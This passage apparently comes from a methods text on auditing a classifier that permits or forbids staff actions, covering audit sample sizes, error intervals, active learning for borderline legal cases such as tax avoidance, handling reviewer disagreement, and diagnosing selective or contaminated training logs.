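The classifier trained on the selective log forbids 400 of the pool's 1,000 acts. If reviewers check a random 100 of those 400 and find that 50 were permitted, the 95% interval for the share of prohibitions that are wrong is about 40% to 60%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many acts.

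Reviewers also check 300 of the 600 acts that the classifier permits and find no violations. If 1% of such acts were violations, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the firm can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. In general, when an audit finds no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about three divided by the number of acts checked. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require checking 3,000 acts and still finding none.

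These are rates per verdict, but the firm also wants to know what share of permitted acts it blocks. Half of the 400 prohibitions blocked permitted acts, and another 600 permitted acts passed, so the estimated share is 200/800, or 25%. The interval runs from about 21% to 29%, compared with the 2% estimated from the held-out log.

When violations are rare, a classifier can miss a large share of them even if few of the acts it permits are violations. Suppose it permits 9,500 of 10,000 acts and forbids 500, of which 250 are real violations. A 1% limit on violations among the permitted acts allows up to 95 missed violations, so the classifier could be missing 95 of 345 violations, or 28%.

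Reviewers shouldn't see the classifier's verdict, since they may go along with it. They may also need more than the log's fields. If the software logs an address disclosure as "account viewed", only the call recording will reveal it. Once the firm has used an audit to improve the classifier, it needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

### Which acts to send to reviewers

A random audit is a good way to measure errors but an inefficient way to find the line between permitted and forbidden acts, because most acts are nowhere near it. Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues (2023), in *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?*, combine simulation with *active learning*, in which a program chooses the cases it wants a person to label. They had in mind rules that are hard to write down, such as the boundary between tax planning and tax avoidance. Their method works like this:

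1. A simulated agent looks for the most profitable course of action that the written rules allow.
2. The program makes many small changes to that course, to produce similar ones.
3. A legal expert labels a few of them, and the program spreads those labels to similar cases as scores from −1 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). It mostly asks about cases with scores near zero.
4. The program fits a simple rule to the results. If the expert accepts the rule, the agent has to obey it from then on, and the process starts again.

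The test used a grid of 64 squares with two forbidden regions unknown to the agent. With five questions per round, the program generally blocked a significant part of both regions within three rounds. Some forbidden squares remained open, but no advantageous path still crossed them. When the questions happened to cover less informative squares, some advantageous forbidden paths could remain open.

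Fratrič and colleagues focus on borderline cases because one step can change whether a scheme is compliant. In their tax example, a company avoids tax by passing royalties through a chain of subsidiaries. If the parent also licenses its intellectual property directly to the company that earns the profits, the arrangement becomes compliant. Fratrič and colleagues consider the method's reliance on similarity its main weakness, because no general measure reliably identifies similar legal cases.

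If the firm asked reviewers only about acts with borderline scores, it would miss its PU classifier's worst mistake. Closures score 0.08, far below the cut-off of one half, so no reviewer would see one. The scores of Fratrič and colleagues have less of this problem, because a case unlike anything the expert has labeled also gets a score near zero. The firm should also send reviewers a few acts of every kind that its classifier confidently forbids. Ten closures would be enough, because if only 8% of closures were permitted, the chance that all ten would pass review would be less than one in a billion.

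The firm has to keep the answers from these targeted reviews out of its error estimates. About half of 100 borderline acts should turn out to be violations, so finding that many doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong overall.

### When reviewers disagree

Fratrič and colleagues assume that the authorities rule consistently, but a firm's reviewers may not. Suppose two reviewers separately judge the same 100 prohibitions. They agree that 40 of the acts were permitted and 40 were forbidden, but disagree on the other 20. Between 40% and 60% of the prohibitions could be wrongful, depending on who is right about those 20, before allowing for sampling error.

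How to handle the 20 depends on why the reviewers disagreed. If a fact is missing from the record, the firm can look it up. If a reviewer was careless, a third opinion will usually settle it. But if the reviewers understand the norm differently, for example if one thinks a customer's husband may hear her address and the other doesn't, the result of a majority vote just depends on who was on the panel. Whoever is responsible for the norm should decide the point, and the firm should relabel similar cases to match. Until then, it is more honest to report both figures and have the classifier refer such acts to a person.

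Reviewers' careless mistakes matter most when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly label 2% of compliant acts as violations, they will report about six violations in 300 permitted acts even if there are none. Rechecking those six takes little time.

### Telling a wrong π, a selective log and a contaminated log apart

If the audit shows that the classifier is making mistakes, comparing its scores with the audited results for each kind of act helps to locate the cause. These are the scores the firm would get by comparing shares:

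| Situation | Routine acts | Closures | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share permitted, according to the audit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random log, π wrongly set at 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Selective log, π = 0.8 | 1.31 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Selective log, π estimated from it as 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Random log with 30 disclosures mixed in, π = 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A wrong π changes every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays correct and a better estimate corrects all the scores. Selective logging distorts some scores more than others, and the wrongful prohibitions cluster in kinds of act that are scarce in the log. The two faults often occur together, since a selective log also tends to lower the estimate of π. If the firm replaces its estimate of 0.61 with the audited 0.8 and closures still score 0.08, either the log is selective or the pool comes from a different population, so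 the firm should also check whether the log and the pool cover the same staff.

When the log contains violations, the classifier gives scores above zero to acts that the audit finds are always forbidden. The most reliable check for this contamination is to audit the log itself. If 3% of its records are violations, a random sample of 100 will include at least one about 95% of the time. Reviewers should also check a few log records of every rare kind, where violations distort the scores most.

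If the firm finds all three faults, it should remove the violations from the log first, because weighting would multiply any that remain. It can then weight the remaining records, using the audited share of permitted acts for π instead of an estimate from the log.
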